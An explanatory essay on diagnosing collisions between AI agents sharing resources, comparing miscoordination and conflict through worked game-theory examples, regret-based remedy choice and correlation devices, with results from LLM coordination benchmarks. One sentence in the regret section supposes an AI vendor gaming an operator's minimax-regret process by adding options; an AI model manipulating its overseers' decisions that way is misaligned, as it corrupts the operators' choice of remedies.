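# Mediators, correlation devices and mutual transparency when the cause of a multi-agent failure is unknown

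## Two kinds of failure that can leave the same record

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with tools, that plans and acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Companies now run many agents in the same codebases and computer systems, and a group of agents can reach a result that is bad for all of them even when each works well alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which wanted cooperation breaks down. In miscoordination, the agents have the same or nearly the same objective but choose incompatible actions. In conflict, their objectives differ in part, and they reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others.

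The usual remedies also differ. Miscoordination calls for something like a convention about who does what, while conflict calls for something like a penalty or an enforceable contract. Other remedies might help in both cases: a device that recommends an action to each agent, a trusted mediator, or an arrangement that lets agents inspect each other's information and decision procedures. These matter most when nobody can tell which kind of failure took place, which can easily happen.

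### One collision, three games

Suppose two agents share a test server. A complete and accurate log shows that both claimed the whole machine at the same moment and their jobs overwrote each other, destroying the work. Why did the collision happen?

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is by that player's own objective. Here the players are the two agents, and each can Claim (take the whole server) or Yield (hold back). The log records the actions but not the payoffs, and at least three sets of payoffs fit it.

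In the shared-job game, both agents work for one principal, and either could run the single job that needs doing. If exactly one claims the server, the job gets done and each agent gets 4. Each gets 0 if both claim, because the runs corrupt each other, or if both yield, because nobody runs the job.

In Chicken, each agent has its own job. If both yield, the jobs run side by side at half speed and each agent gets 6. If one claims and the other yields, the claimer gets 7 and the yielder gets leftover capacity worth 2. If both claim, the server crashes and both get 0.

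The story for the Prisoner's Dilemma is mostly the same, except that an agent that yields to a claimer loses its job entirely and gets 0, while two agents that collide each keep a place in the next day's queue, worth 1.

| Own action against the other's (own payoff first) | Shared job | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against Claim | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Claim against Yield | 4, 4 | 7, 2 | 7, 0 |
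| Yield against Claim | 4, 4 | 2, 7 | 0, 7 |
| Yield against Yield | 0, 0 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |

The collision is wasteful in all three games because it leaves room for a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. In the shared-job game and in Chicken, one agent yielding while the other claims would be enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents would have to yield.

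In both Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, claiming against an agent that yields brings 7 instead of 6. The games differ in the best response to an agent that claims. In Chicken, yielding is better because it brings 2 instead of 0, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma, claiming is better because it brings 1 instead of 0. Claiming is therefore a dominant action in the Prisoner's Dilemma, meaning that it is best whatever the other agent does, but not in Chicken. This difference depends entirely on what an agent would have got by yielding to a claimer, and nobody yielded on the day of the log.

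The standard prediction for how a game will go is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one, the collision. In the shared-job game and in Chicken, the collision is not an equilibrium, since either agent could have done better by yielding. Each of these games has two equilibria in which one agent claims and the other yields, but agents that must move simultaneously, with no history and nothing to distinguish one agent from the other, have no way to settle who takes which role.

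Such agents can randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. When both agents mix in the same way, the equilibrium probability of claiming, *p*, has to make Claim and Yield equally good, because if one action did better, an agent would choose it every time. In the shared-job game, claiming gives 4(1 − *p*) on average and yielding gives 4*p*, so *p* is 1/2 and each agent expects 2. In Chicken, claiming gives 7(1 − *p*) and yielding gives 6(1 − *p*) + 2*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 1/3, where each agent expects 14/3, or about 4.67. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents claim with certainty and each gets 1.

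| Unaided symmetric play | Shared job | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an agent claims | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Expected payoff to each agent | 2 | 4.67 | 1 |
| Chance that both claim | 1/4 | 1/9 | 1 |
| Best payoff that both could have at once | 4 | 6 | 6 |

### What one collision supports

The chances of a collision allow a first attempt at a diagnosis. By Bayes' rule, we multiply each game's prior probability by the chance that it would produce the log, then rescale the results to add up to 1. If the three games start out equally likely, the weights are 1/4, 1/9 and 1, which rescale to 9/49 (18%) for the shared-job game, 4/49 (8%) for Chicken and 36/49 (73%) for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

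So one collision is evidence for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but an operator who acted on that diagnosis would still be wrong about one time in four. The 73% also depends on assumptions that may well fail.

The assumption of equal priors is the easiest to challenge, because an operator often knows who deployed the agents, and two agents with one owner are more likely to share an objective. If the shared-job game starts at 80% and the other two games at 10% each, the same collision lowers it to 64% and raises the Prisoner's Dilemma to 32%. But having one owner doesn't guarantee a shared objective. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, gives the example of an organisation that allots its team of agents a fixed daily pool of credits for a software service. Each agent does better on its own task by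 spending freely, but together they exhaust the pool and every task stalls. The framework rightly classes this as a failure of strategy and incentives, even though one organisation owns all the agents.

The assumption that agents play the equilibrium looks worse. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) covers 15 frontier models and 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, many of them built on these same games. Both agents cooperated in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, where the equilibrium prediction is zero, and in 77% of the Chicken scenarios. Collisions can therefore have occurred in at most 53% of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios and 23% of the Chicken scenarios. Using these ceilings in the calculation instead of 1 and 1/9, while keeping 1/4 for the shared job, lowers the probability of the Prisoner's Dilemma from 73% to about 52%. The benchmark's payoffs differ from those in the table, so this only roughly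 indicates how much the answer can change.

More logs help identify the game if agents randomise afresh at every encounter. A second independent collision would then raise the probability of the Prisoner's Dilemma from 73% to 93%, and a single log in which either agent yielded would rule it out, at least for agents that play the equilibrium. But if training permanently fixed whether each agent claims, the first collision shows that both do, and later collisions between them are certain in all three games. Even a hundred collisions would therefore leave the odds at 9 to 4 to 36.

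There is evidence for both in language models. In the Chicken experiments in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), most models began with the equilibrium mixture for the game's payoffs, backing down 90% of the time. When the models were given a score for how similar the other agent was, they backed down more often, usually every time, so a small change of context was enough to turn a mixture into a fixed rule.

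Fixed rules cause particular trouble when the agents are copies of one model. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests this with the Dining Philosophers, a classic concurrent computing problem. Five agents sit in a ring with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five follow the same deterministic rule and reach left first, every fork is taken and nobody eats. When the agents moved simultaneously, the language models' deadlock rates ranged from 25% of runs (GPT-5.2) to 90% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), compared with 13% for agents that picked legal actions at random. With 20 to 30 runs per model, GPT-5.2's rate is statistically indistinguishable from the random agents' rate, but no model did better than they did.

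*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in two-player games much closer to the ones here. Sinishaw and colleagues told each of thirteen models only that its counterpart ran the same model, allowed no communication, and scored the joint result so that 0 matched the equilibrium, +1 the best possible outcome and −1 the worst. The two commercially hosted models beat the equilibrium in nearly every type of game. Several smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination games, where players gain by choosing differently. The shared-job game is of this type, and a score of −0.5 in it would mean that the agents split the roles a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if they flipped coins. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that identical reasoning helps two copies make the same choice but gives them no way to make different ones.

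Collisions between copies are therefore weaker evidence of a clash of interests. If two copies always make the same choice, and claim with the equilibrium probabilities, they collide half the time in the shared-job game and a third of the time in Chicken. The probability that the game was a Prisoner's Dilemma is then 6/11, or about 55%.

An investigator could also read what the principals told the agents to do. This would often help, but it would not always be enough, because an agent's behaviour depends on how it interprets an instruction while running. Reid and colleagues trace both miscoordination and strategic failures to the gap between what a principal meant and how the agent interpreted it. They also describe cases where a complete record still leaves the cause unclear, because the decisive step may be hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step if the harm arose from many individually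 reasonable actions. In those cases, they are asking which agent or step to hold responsible. In the server log, both agents and both steps are known, but the diagnosis is still missing because it depends on payoffs.

### Where the labels stop helping

Hammond and colleagues count a failure as miscoordination only if the agents rank the outcomes identically, or nearly so. It isn't enough for the agents' objectives to mirror each other, as they do when two agents each want a prize that only one can have. The shared-job game meets this standard, since both agents get 4 no matter which of them does the work.

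Their driving experiment passes too, and is a very clean example. They further trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on US driving rules, which tell drivers to pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull left. A separate vision model described simulated road scenes to both. In each scene, an ambulance came up from behind on a two-lane road, and each model chose a discrete move such as changing lane. The run counted as a failure if the moves blocked the ambulance. Pairs of ordinary GPT-3.5 models failed in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the pair trained on different national rules failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%).

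Neither car gained anything by blocking the ambulance, and each did exactly what its own convention prescribed. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and Hammond and colleagues say that the set-up may not reflect real cars with real sensors. A better model might well suspect that the other car follows foreign rules, but it would still have to find out which rules before the ambulance arrived. The cause is clear in this case because the experimenters wrote the objectives and the conventions themselves. Someone who had only the 31 failed runs, and did not know how the models had been trained, could not rule out that each car was trying to keep the better lane.

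Hammond and colleagues define conflict much more loosely, as any outcome that is not on the Pareto frontier (the set of outcomes where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off) in a setting where interests partly diverge. This includes wars, lawsuits, an overfished lake, and a dispute in which each side knows its own strength but must guess the other's. They acknowledge that many people use the word more narrowly. They reserve a third label, collusion, for cooperation that nobody else wants.

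On these definitions, a collision in Chicken is conflict, as is a collision in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With equal priors, the combined probability of conflict given the server log is 40/49, or about 82%, but the operator can't work out what to do from that figure.

Under one possible convention, the agent with the lower serial number claims and the other yields. In the shared-job game, this gives both agents 4. In Chicken, it gives 7 to the agent that claims and 2 to the one that yields, which still complies because claiming would cause a crash and leave it with 0. So a remedy for miscoordination can prevent the collision in a game that counts as conflict. The convention fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the agent that should yield gets 0 by complying and 1 by claiming, so both agents claim and collide. A penalty heavy enough to stop all claiming gives both agents 6 in Chicken and the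 Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the shared-job game it guarantees that nobody does the job.

Chicken combines conflict with a coordination problem. The agents disagree about which equilibrium is better, which makes it a conflict, but they also have to settle on the same equilibrium, as in the shared-job game. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and list a multiplicity of equilibria among the causes of conflict. The boundary is blurred even without Chicken. If the agent that did the shared job got 5 and the other still got 4, their interests would diverge a little, but hardly anyone would choose a different remedy.

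Other authors use the labels differently. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) applies "miscoordination" to individually rational agents that miss a deal from which all could gain, such as licensing agents that each push for maximum short-term revenue. Hammond and colleagues would call that conflict. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) compared 74 documents that classify AI risks and found that this kind of confusion is common in writing about AI risk generally. Only 7% of the documents included multi-agent risks, so there has been little pressure to agree on terms.

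A third possible cause, unrelated to payoffs, is that the agents may just be bad at the task. Hammond and colleagues treat incompetence separately from their failure modes, and they expect miscoordination to fade as models improve, while conflict could get worse. Models still fail at basic coordination, however. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models, including GPT-6 Astra, 600 computer tasks in which other agents supplied outdated or contradictory information. The best model fully completed 28.7% of the tasks. Even frontier models failed more than 58% of the closing actions, often because they did not release a shared lock or hand a task over. An agent that finishes its work but never releases its claim can produce the server log without any strategic reasoning.

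Lack of skill can also leave the same record as the other causes. *CooperBench* (2026) traces the failures of paired coding agents to three gaps in ability: they leave out key information, they don't do what they promised, and they fail to anticipate what their partner is doing. An observer can't tell a promise broken through incompetence from one broken for gain. What looks like incompetence may also be the lack of a rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of its Dining Philosophers runs. After Hasan and BusiReddyGari added a paragraph to its prompt telling even-numbered agents to reach right first and odd-numbered agents to reach left first, it did not deadlock in any of 20 runs.

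## What it means for a remedy to survive a wrong diagnosis

The operator of the test server can act without first settling why the two jobs collided. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that when the evidence fits several hypotheses, a decision maker need not accept one and reject the others. He separates the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, which more data will resolve, from an identification problem, which more data of the same kind will not. The operator faces an identification problem if training has fixed both agents to claim, because further collisions add no information. The operator can still work out how each remedy would perform in each game that remains possible.

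### A fine and a convention in the wrong game

Suppose the operator assumes a conflict and charges a fine of 2 to any agent that claims. In Chicken, claiming against an agent that yields now brings 5 instead of 7, which is less than the 6 from yielding. Claiming against an agent that claims brings −2, which is less than the 2 from yielding. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same comparisons are 5 against 6 and −1 against 0. Yielding is now dominant in both games, so the operator doesn't need to know which one the agents are playing. Either way, each agent yields and gets 6, and nobody pays the fine.

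In the shared-job game, an agent that claims alone now gets 2 while its partner gets 4. If both claim, each gets −2, and if both yield, each still gets 0. When both agents claim with the same probability *p*, claiming gives 2(1 − *p*) − 2*p* and yielding gives 4*p*, so the equilibrium *p* falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and each agent expects 1 instead of 2. Half of that loss is fines, which the principal might recover. The other half is lost to everyone, because the chance that the job gets done drops from 1/2 to 3/8.

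An operator who watched only for collisions would miss this, because collisions fall from 1/4 of encounters to 1/16 while encounters in which nobody runs the job rise from 1/4 to 9/16. The fine is meant to remedy conflict, but here it creates one. The agents didn't care who did the work before the fine, and now each would rather the other did it.

The opposite mistake is to assume miscoordination and announce that agent 1 claims and agent 2 yields. This is the serial-number convention, which works in the shared-job game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 2 ignores it, so both agents still get 1.

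Chicken is the exception. Agent 2 does comply, and collisions stop, but Agent 2's payoff falls from an expected 4.67 to 2. The pair's average payoff also falls, from 4.67 to 4.5, because the convention rules out both agents yielding, which is the best outcome for the pair and one that unaided agents reach 4/9 of the time.

### Four claims that "robust" can make

Someone who calls a remedy robust to misdiagnosis could mean any of these:

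- Harmlessness: no agent does worse than it would with no remedy, whichever diagnosis is true.
- Improvement: the agents' average payoff rises, whichever diagnosis is true.
- Low regret: the remedy never falls far short of the best remedy for the true diagnosis.
- Payoff tolerance: the diagnosis is right, and the remedy still works if the payoffs differ slightly from the estimates.

Doing nothing is harmless by definition, but it improves nothing and leaves the average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma 5 below the best joint outcome. An improvement can also be very small. A supervisor who imposes the best joint outcome in one encounter in a hundred improves all three games, but raises the average in the Prisoner's Dilemma only from 1 to 1.05. Because improvement here means only a higher average, a remedy can improve a game and still harm one of the agents.

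Low regret doesn't guarantee the other two either. Suppose a remedy always produces the best outcome, but running it lowers each agent's payoff by 0.1. Its regret is never more than 0.1, but if the collision was a freak event between agents that normally do as well as possible, the remedy makes both of them slightly worse off.

In the three running games, unaided agents fall short of the best joint payoff by 2, 1.33 and 5. A remedy whose shortfall is always below 1.33 must therefore raise the average payoff in every game, so a shortfall below 1.33 can count as "low" here.

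Tolerating errors in the payoffs is different from surviving a wrong diagnosis, because it assumes the diagnosis is right. With a fine of 2, yielding stays dominant in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma as long as claiming against a yielder is worth less than 8, so the estimate of 7 can be too low by almost 1. A fine of 1.2 would also work on the estimated payoffs, and it would do less damage in the shared-job game, where each agent would expect 1.4. But it fails if the 7 is really 7.3. A larger fine therefore tolerates larger payoff errors if the conflict diagnosis is right, but does more damage if that diagnosis is wrong.

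*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) makes a similar distinction between two research traditions. Work on "robust decisions" usually starts from one model and considers an often small neighbourhood around it. Statistical decision theory judges a decision in every state of the world that the planner thinks possible. The second approach therefore deals with misdiagnosis, while the first does so only if the neighbourhood is wide enough to contain the rival diagnoses.

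### Regret and its main rival

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, gives the standard definition of regret, although he preferred to call it "loss" because he thought "regret" too emotional. For a remedy *r* in a game *g*, with *u* as the payoff,

regret(*r*, *g*) = max over all listed remedies *r′* of *u*(*r′*, *g*) − *u*(*r*, *g*).

The minimax-regret rule selects the remedy whose largest regret across the games is smallest. Here *u* is the two agents' average payoff, and the table gives regrets in brackets.

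| Remedy | Shared job | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 2 (2) | 4.67 (1.33) | 1 (5) | 5 |
| Fine of 2 | 1 (3) | 6 (0) | 6 (0) | 3 |
| Agent 1 claims | 4 (0) | 4.5 (1.5) | 1 (5) | 5 |

*Choosing Treatment Policies Under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2011) begins with dominance, discarding any policy that another policy matches or beats in every state. That doesn't help here, since even doing nothing is not discarded. It beats the fine in the shared-job game and beats the convention in Chicken. Under minimax regret, the fine is the best choice.

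Comparing worst payoffs can't rank the remedies in this table, because the worst payoff is 1 for each of them. Savage objected to that rule more generally, using the example of a ladder that might be defective. Someone who only wants to avoid the worst payoff will throw the ladder away and buy another, no matter how many tests indicate that it is sound.

The main alternative to minimax regret is to maximise expected payoff, which requires a probability for each game. With equal priors, the probabilities after one collision are 18% for the shared-job game, 8% for Chicken and 73% for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The fine then has an expected payoff of 5.08 and the convention 1.84, so both rules favour the fine. They disagree if the agents have one owner and the shared-job game had a prior of 80%. After the collision its probability is 64%, with 4% for Chicken and 32% for the Prisoner's Dilemma,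 and the convention has the higher expected payoff, 3.05 to 2.79. Minimax regret still favours the fine because it doesn't use the probabilities.

Savage thought that ignoring probabilities could be absurd. Writing in 1954, he imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under the minimax regret rule, you would flip a coin to decide whether to take it, though almost anyone would have bet on the engines. In the preface to the 1972 edition, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. He still allowed the rule as a compromise when its largest regret is small compared with the possible losses from other serious options and the person's own probabilities are too vague to act on. A largest regret of 3, against 5 for the alternatives, is not a very convincing example of a small one.

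Manski (2025) is much more favourable to minimax regret. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, he recommends it when no probability distribution is credible, because a decision with small maximum regret is close to optimal in every state. The server's operator is somewhere between having a credible distribution and having none. The 73% figure for the Prisoner's Dilemma was fragile, but choosing between these two remedies doesn't require a precise figure. If Chicken is very unlikely, the convention has the higher expected payoff only when the shared-job game is more than 5/8 likely. Knowing who owns the agents might be enough to tell whether it is, and it would be odd to ignore that information.

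An operator with many pairs of agents can also split them between two remedies. Manski shows that when each of two treatments is better in some states, splitting the population between them minimizes the maximum regret. The share that gets treatment B is M(B)/[M(A) + M(B)], where M(B) is the most by which B beats A in any state, and M(A) is the most by which A beats B. The convention beats the fine by at most 3, and the fine beats the convention by at most 5, so 3/8 of the pairs should get the convention and 5/8 the fine. This lowers the largest regret to 1.875, from 3 when every pair gets the fine. The average payoff also rises in all three games, which neither remedy achieves alone, though the fined pairs are still worse off if the game is the shared job.

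The split can also reveal which game the pairs face, provided they all face the same one and play its equilibrium. If agent 2 ignores the convention, the game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If agent 2 complies, the game is Chicken if the fined pairs never claim and the shared-job game if they sometimes do. The planner can then revise the shares as results come in, a general method Manski calls adaptive diversification.

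### Which remedies and which games are on the list

The standard objection to regret is that it depends on the available options, including those nobody chooses. Suppose a past log has ruled out the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agents have no serial numbers or anything else to base a convention on. The operator can impose a fine on claims or do nothing. Then someone suggests shutting one agent down. This gets the shared job done, but in Chicken it gives 7 to the remaining agent and 0 to the other.

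| Remedy | Average payoff in shared job, Chicken | Largest regret without the shutdown option | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 2, 4.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Fine of 2 | 1, 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Shut one agent down | 4, 3.5 | – | 2.5 |

Adding the suggested shutdown to the options changes the rule's choice from the fine to doing nothing, even though the rule doesn't select the shutdown itself. Savage credits this objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff and compares the switch to a customer changing from chicken to duck on learning that the butcher also has geese. He concedes that a rule with this property can't be said to select the best act, and defends it only as a rule of thumb.

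Anderson and Zachary (2022) prove in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that if an option is the cheapest in even one scenario, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable extra option. They also show that, under mild conditions, a rule based on regrets can avoid depending on such additions only if it amounts to minimising expected cost for some set of probabilities. Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret to decide each year which network projects to start, and a firm that proposes projects could try to game such a process. An AI vendor that proposes remedies to an operator could try the same.

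One reply is that some added options ought to matter. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) requires only that an option which is never strictly the best in any state must not change the choice among the others. The shutdown is strictly the best of the three in the shared-job game, so adding it shows that choosing the fine forgoes more payoff there than the operator had realised. Another simple fix for the running games is to measure regret against the best payoff that both agents could have at once (4, 6 and 6). Adding a remedy doesn't change those ceilings, but every remedy may then look bad for missing a payoff that no remedy can reach.

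The fix doesn't help with choosing a payoff measure. When all three games are possible, shutting one agent down has a largest regret of 2.5, which is lower than the fine's, even though in Chicken it leaves one agent with 0 instead of an expected 4.67. The average payoff doesn't show that loss, so a check for harmlessness has to look at each agent separately.

Minimax regret also doesn't help the operator decide which games to list. Anderson and Zachary warn that minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Removing the Prisoner's Dilemma from the original three games cuts the convention's largest regret from 5 to 1.5, and the rule then selects the convention instead of the fine. The rule gives the same answer whether the chance of the Prisoner's Dilemma is 1% or 73%, but a different answer when the chance is zero. *Decision Theory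 with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) multiplies the regret in each state by a weight, which is the degree to which that state belongs on the list. If the shared-job game and Chicken have full weight, the convention beats the fine whenever the Prisoner's Dilemma has a weight below 0.6. This removes the sudden jump, but the operator has to choose the weights, which may be no easier than choosing probabilities.

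### Coalitions and faulty agents

The literature on mediators uses "robust" in another sense. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) defines a (*k*, *t*)-robust equilibrium as one that withstands both coalitions of up to *k* agents that deviate together for their own gain and up to *t* faulty agents that may do anything. With *k* = 1 and *t* = 0, this is a Nash equilibrium. This kind of robustness concerns uncertainty about how agents will behave in a given game, whereas a misdiagnosis is a mistake about which game they are in.

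The fine of 2 shows that a remedy can have one of these properties and lack another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two agents can't gain by abandoning mutual yielding together, because no joint action gives either of them more than 6. But if one agent is faulty and always claims, the other keeps yielding and gets 0, which is worse than the 1 it would have had without the fine. In the shared-job game, the fine does harm even when there is no coalition and no fault.

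## Correlation devices: recommendations that each agent wants to follow

The serial-number convention gives agent 1 the server every time. A traffic light settles the same kind of dispute at a crossroads without favouring either road. The lecture notes *Correlated equilibrium* give an example in which a driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and two drivers who both go get −100 each. Without a light, each driver in the symmetric equilibrium stops with probability 100/101 and has an expected payoff of 0, because the rare crashes offset the gains from going. A light that shows green to each road half the time gives each driver 1/2 on average, with no crashes. The light needs no enforcement, since a driver who sees red knows that the other road has green, and waiting is better than crashing.

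The general theory began with Aumann's *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974). Forges and Ray (2024), in a retrospective with the same title, describe one of his examples, which has the Chicken payoffs used here. A device picks A, B or C with equal probability. Agent 1 learns only whether it picked A, and agent 2 learns only whether it picked C. Agent 1 claims on A, agent 2 claims on C, and otherwise they yield. They never collide, and on B they both yield. Neither can gain by departing from this plan, and each expects 5. No Nash equilibrium of the game gives both agents that much.

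Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses a simpler version. Chance picks a joint action, and each agent learns only its own part. A correlation device is a source of linked recommendations like this, with no power to enforce them. Sending only recommended actions loses nothing, because if claiming is an agent's best choice after each of several signals, it is still the best choice when the agent learns only that one of those signals came up.

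### The obedience conditions and the best device for Chicken

Let *p*(*r*, *x*) be the probability that the device recommends *r* to agent *i* and *x* to the other agent, and let *u* be agent *i*'s payoff. The obedience condition for *r* against an alternative action *s* is

Σ *p*(*r*, *x*) [*u*(*r*, *x*) − *u*(*s*, *x*)] ≥ 0, summing over the other agent's actions *x*.

In words, an agent that receives the recommendation *r* and expects the other agent to obey does at least as well by following *r* as by switching to *s*. The agent can't see *x*, but *r* is evidence about *x*, and the weights *p*(*r*, *x*) reflect that. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions that meets this condition for every agent, every recommendation and every alternative.

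Each condition is linear in the probabilities, and so is the agents' average payoff. Finding the device with the highest average payoff is therefore a linear program, which standard software can solve. Aumann notes that this makes correlated equilibria computationally simpler than Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium the agents randomise independently, so the conditions multiply one agent's probabilities by another's and are no longer linear. But the linear program needs a probability for every joint action, and ten agents with two actions each already have 1,024 joint actions.

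Chicken is small enough to solve by hand. Let *a* be the probability that the device tells both agents to yield, *b*₁ that it tells only agent 1 to claim, *b*₂ that it tells only agent 2 to claim, and *c* that it tells both to claim. The average payoff is 6*a* + 4.5(*b*₁ + *b*₂). Agent 1 has two obedience conditions:

- When told to yield: (6 − 7)*a* + (2 − 0)*b*₂ ≥ 0, which means *a* ≤ 2*b*₂.
- When told to claim: (7 − 6)*b*₁ + (0 − 2)*c* ≥ 0, which means *b*₁ ≥ 2*c*.

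Agent 2's conditions are the same with *b*₁ and *b*₂ swapped. Recommending a collision lowers the average payoff and makes the conditions harder to meet, so the best *c* is 0. Adding the two agents' conditions on yielding gives *a* ≤ *b*₁ + *b*₂, and since the probabilities add up to 1, *a* can be at most 1/2. With *c* = 0, the average payoff is 4.5 + 1.5*a*, so the best device recommends that both agents yield with probability 1/2 and that each agent claim alone with probability 1/4, which gives each an expected payoff of 5.25.

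A plain coin that decides who claims has *a* = 0 and gives each agent 4.5, less than the 4.67 from unaided play. Giving the three outcomes equal probability, as in Aumann's example, gives each agent 5. An agent told to yield then knows that the other is equally likely to yield or claim, so it expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from claiming. At *a* = 1/2, an agent told to yield thinks that the other will yield with probability 2/3, and it expects 4.67 from either action. If *a* were any higher, claiming would be the better choice. The device therefore can't achieve the best joint payoff of 6 each, because an agent told to yield will obey only if the other is likely enough to claim.

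How close a device can get to the best joint payoff depends on how bad a collision is. Forges and Ray give a formula for the best symmetric device in games like Chicken. Rearranged, it gives a probability of *L*/(*L* + 2*T*) that the device tells both agents to yield. *L* is what an agent saves by yielding instead of colliding when the other agent claims, and *T* is what it gains by claiming instead of yielding when the other agent yields. Here *L* is 2 and *T* is 1, so the probability is 1/2. *Correlated equilibrium* gives an example where *L* is 10 and *T* is 1. The probability rises to 10/12, and each player gets 1.92 out of a possible 2.

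### Private signals, public signals and plain talk

If both agents can see both recommendations, each knows what the other is about to do. They will then follow a recommended joint action only if it is itself a Nash equilibrium, so a public device can only switch between Nash equilibria. This is enough in the shared-job game, where a public coin gives each agent 4, the highest payoff available. In Chicken, the three equilibria have average payoffs of 4.5, 4.5 and 4.67. No mixture of them exceeds 4.67, which is what the agents expect without a device, so the whole gain from 4.67 to 5.25 depends on keeping each recommendation private. If the device publicly told both agents to yield, each would know that it could safely claim and get 7.

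Software agents may have access to the same files and logs. If a device writes both recommendations where both agents can read them, it is a public device, even if its designer meant the recommendations to be private.

Two agents can flip a public coin by talking. They each send a random bit at the same moment, and if the bits match, agent 1 claims. Neither can bias the result as long as the other's bit is random. But both agents know everything that was said, so talking in a two-agent game has the same limit as a public signal. With four or more agents, private conversations among some of them can replace the correlation device.

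Dodis, Halevi and Rabin proposed a cryptographic solution for two agents. The agents replace the mediator with a secure protocol that gives each its own recommendation and hides the other's. The guarantee depends on the agents having limited computing power. Without a trusted mediator, one agent might see its recommendation first and quit the protocol if it doesn't like it. The other can threaten to retaliate, but the threat is empty if carrying it out would only hurt the agent that made it. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen later showed, in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, that in some two-player games no such cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without relying on empty threats.

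Agents may also act on linked signals that nobody designed, such as timestamps. Aumann proved in 1987 that if all agents start from the same prior probabilities, and each always maximises its expected payoff given what it knows, their behaviour forms a correlated equilibrium whether or not anyone has built a device. The independent mixing used as the baseline for unaided play is only one such equilibrium. Solving the linear program for the lowest and highest average payoffs gives a range of 3.6 to 5.25 in Chicken and 2 to 4 in the shared-job game. So the operator can't be sure that agents without a device are getting 4.67 in Chicken, and they may already have some of the benefit that a device appears to add.

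The most worrying assumption is that the agents share a prior. Aumann describes it as the only part of his model that doesn't follow automatically from the Bayesian approach. Suppose each agent in Chicken believes that the device almost always tells it to claim and the other to yield. Both would be willing to obey and would expect nearly 7, but they can't both be right. The device's operator should therefore publish its probabilities and give the agents a way to check them.

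### One device for two diagnoses

Suppose the operator has ruled out the Prisoner's Dilemma but can't tell whether the agents are in the shared-job game or Chicken. The plain coin is the best device for the shared-job game, but in Chicken it is slightly worse than having no device. The best device for Chicken won't work in the shared-job game. An agent told to yield would think there was a 2/3 chance that the other agent had also been told to yield, so it would claim in order to get the job done.

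A compromise is a device that, with probability *a*, tells both agents to yield, and otherwise tells one to claim and the other to yield, with each agent equally likely to be the one that claims. In the shared-job game, an agent told to yield gets 4 by obeying if the other claims, which has weight (1 − *a*)/2, and 4 by disobeying if the other yields, which has weight *a*, so obeying is at least as good when *a* is at most 1/3. In Chicken the limit is 1/2. An agent told to claim has no reason to disobey in either game, because the other agent is certain to yield. The agents will therefore obey any such device in both games if *a* is at most 1/3.

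The average payoff is 4(1 − *a*) in the shared-job game and 4.5 + 1.5*a* in Chicken. The best device that agents will obey yields 4 in the shared-job game and 5.25 in Chicken, so the shortfalls are 4*a* and 0.75 − 1.5*a*. Raising *a* increases the first shortfall and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at *a* = 3/22, or about 14%, where both are about 0.55.

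| Device | Chance that it tells both to yield | Shared job | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 | 4.67 |
| Plain coin | 0 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Compromise | 3/22 | 3.45 | 4.70 |
| Equal thirds | 1/3 | 2.67 | 5 |
| Best for Chicken | 1/2 | not obeyed | 5.25 |

Unlike the plain coin, the compromise beats unaided play in both games. It also treats the agents equally, which the serial-number convention does not, and in Chicken each expects 4.70 before the draw. An agent that draws a recommendation to yield then expects only 2.96, but over many encounters the two agents take turns at this.

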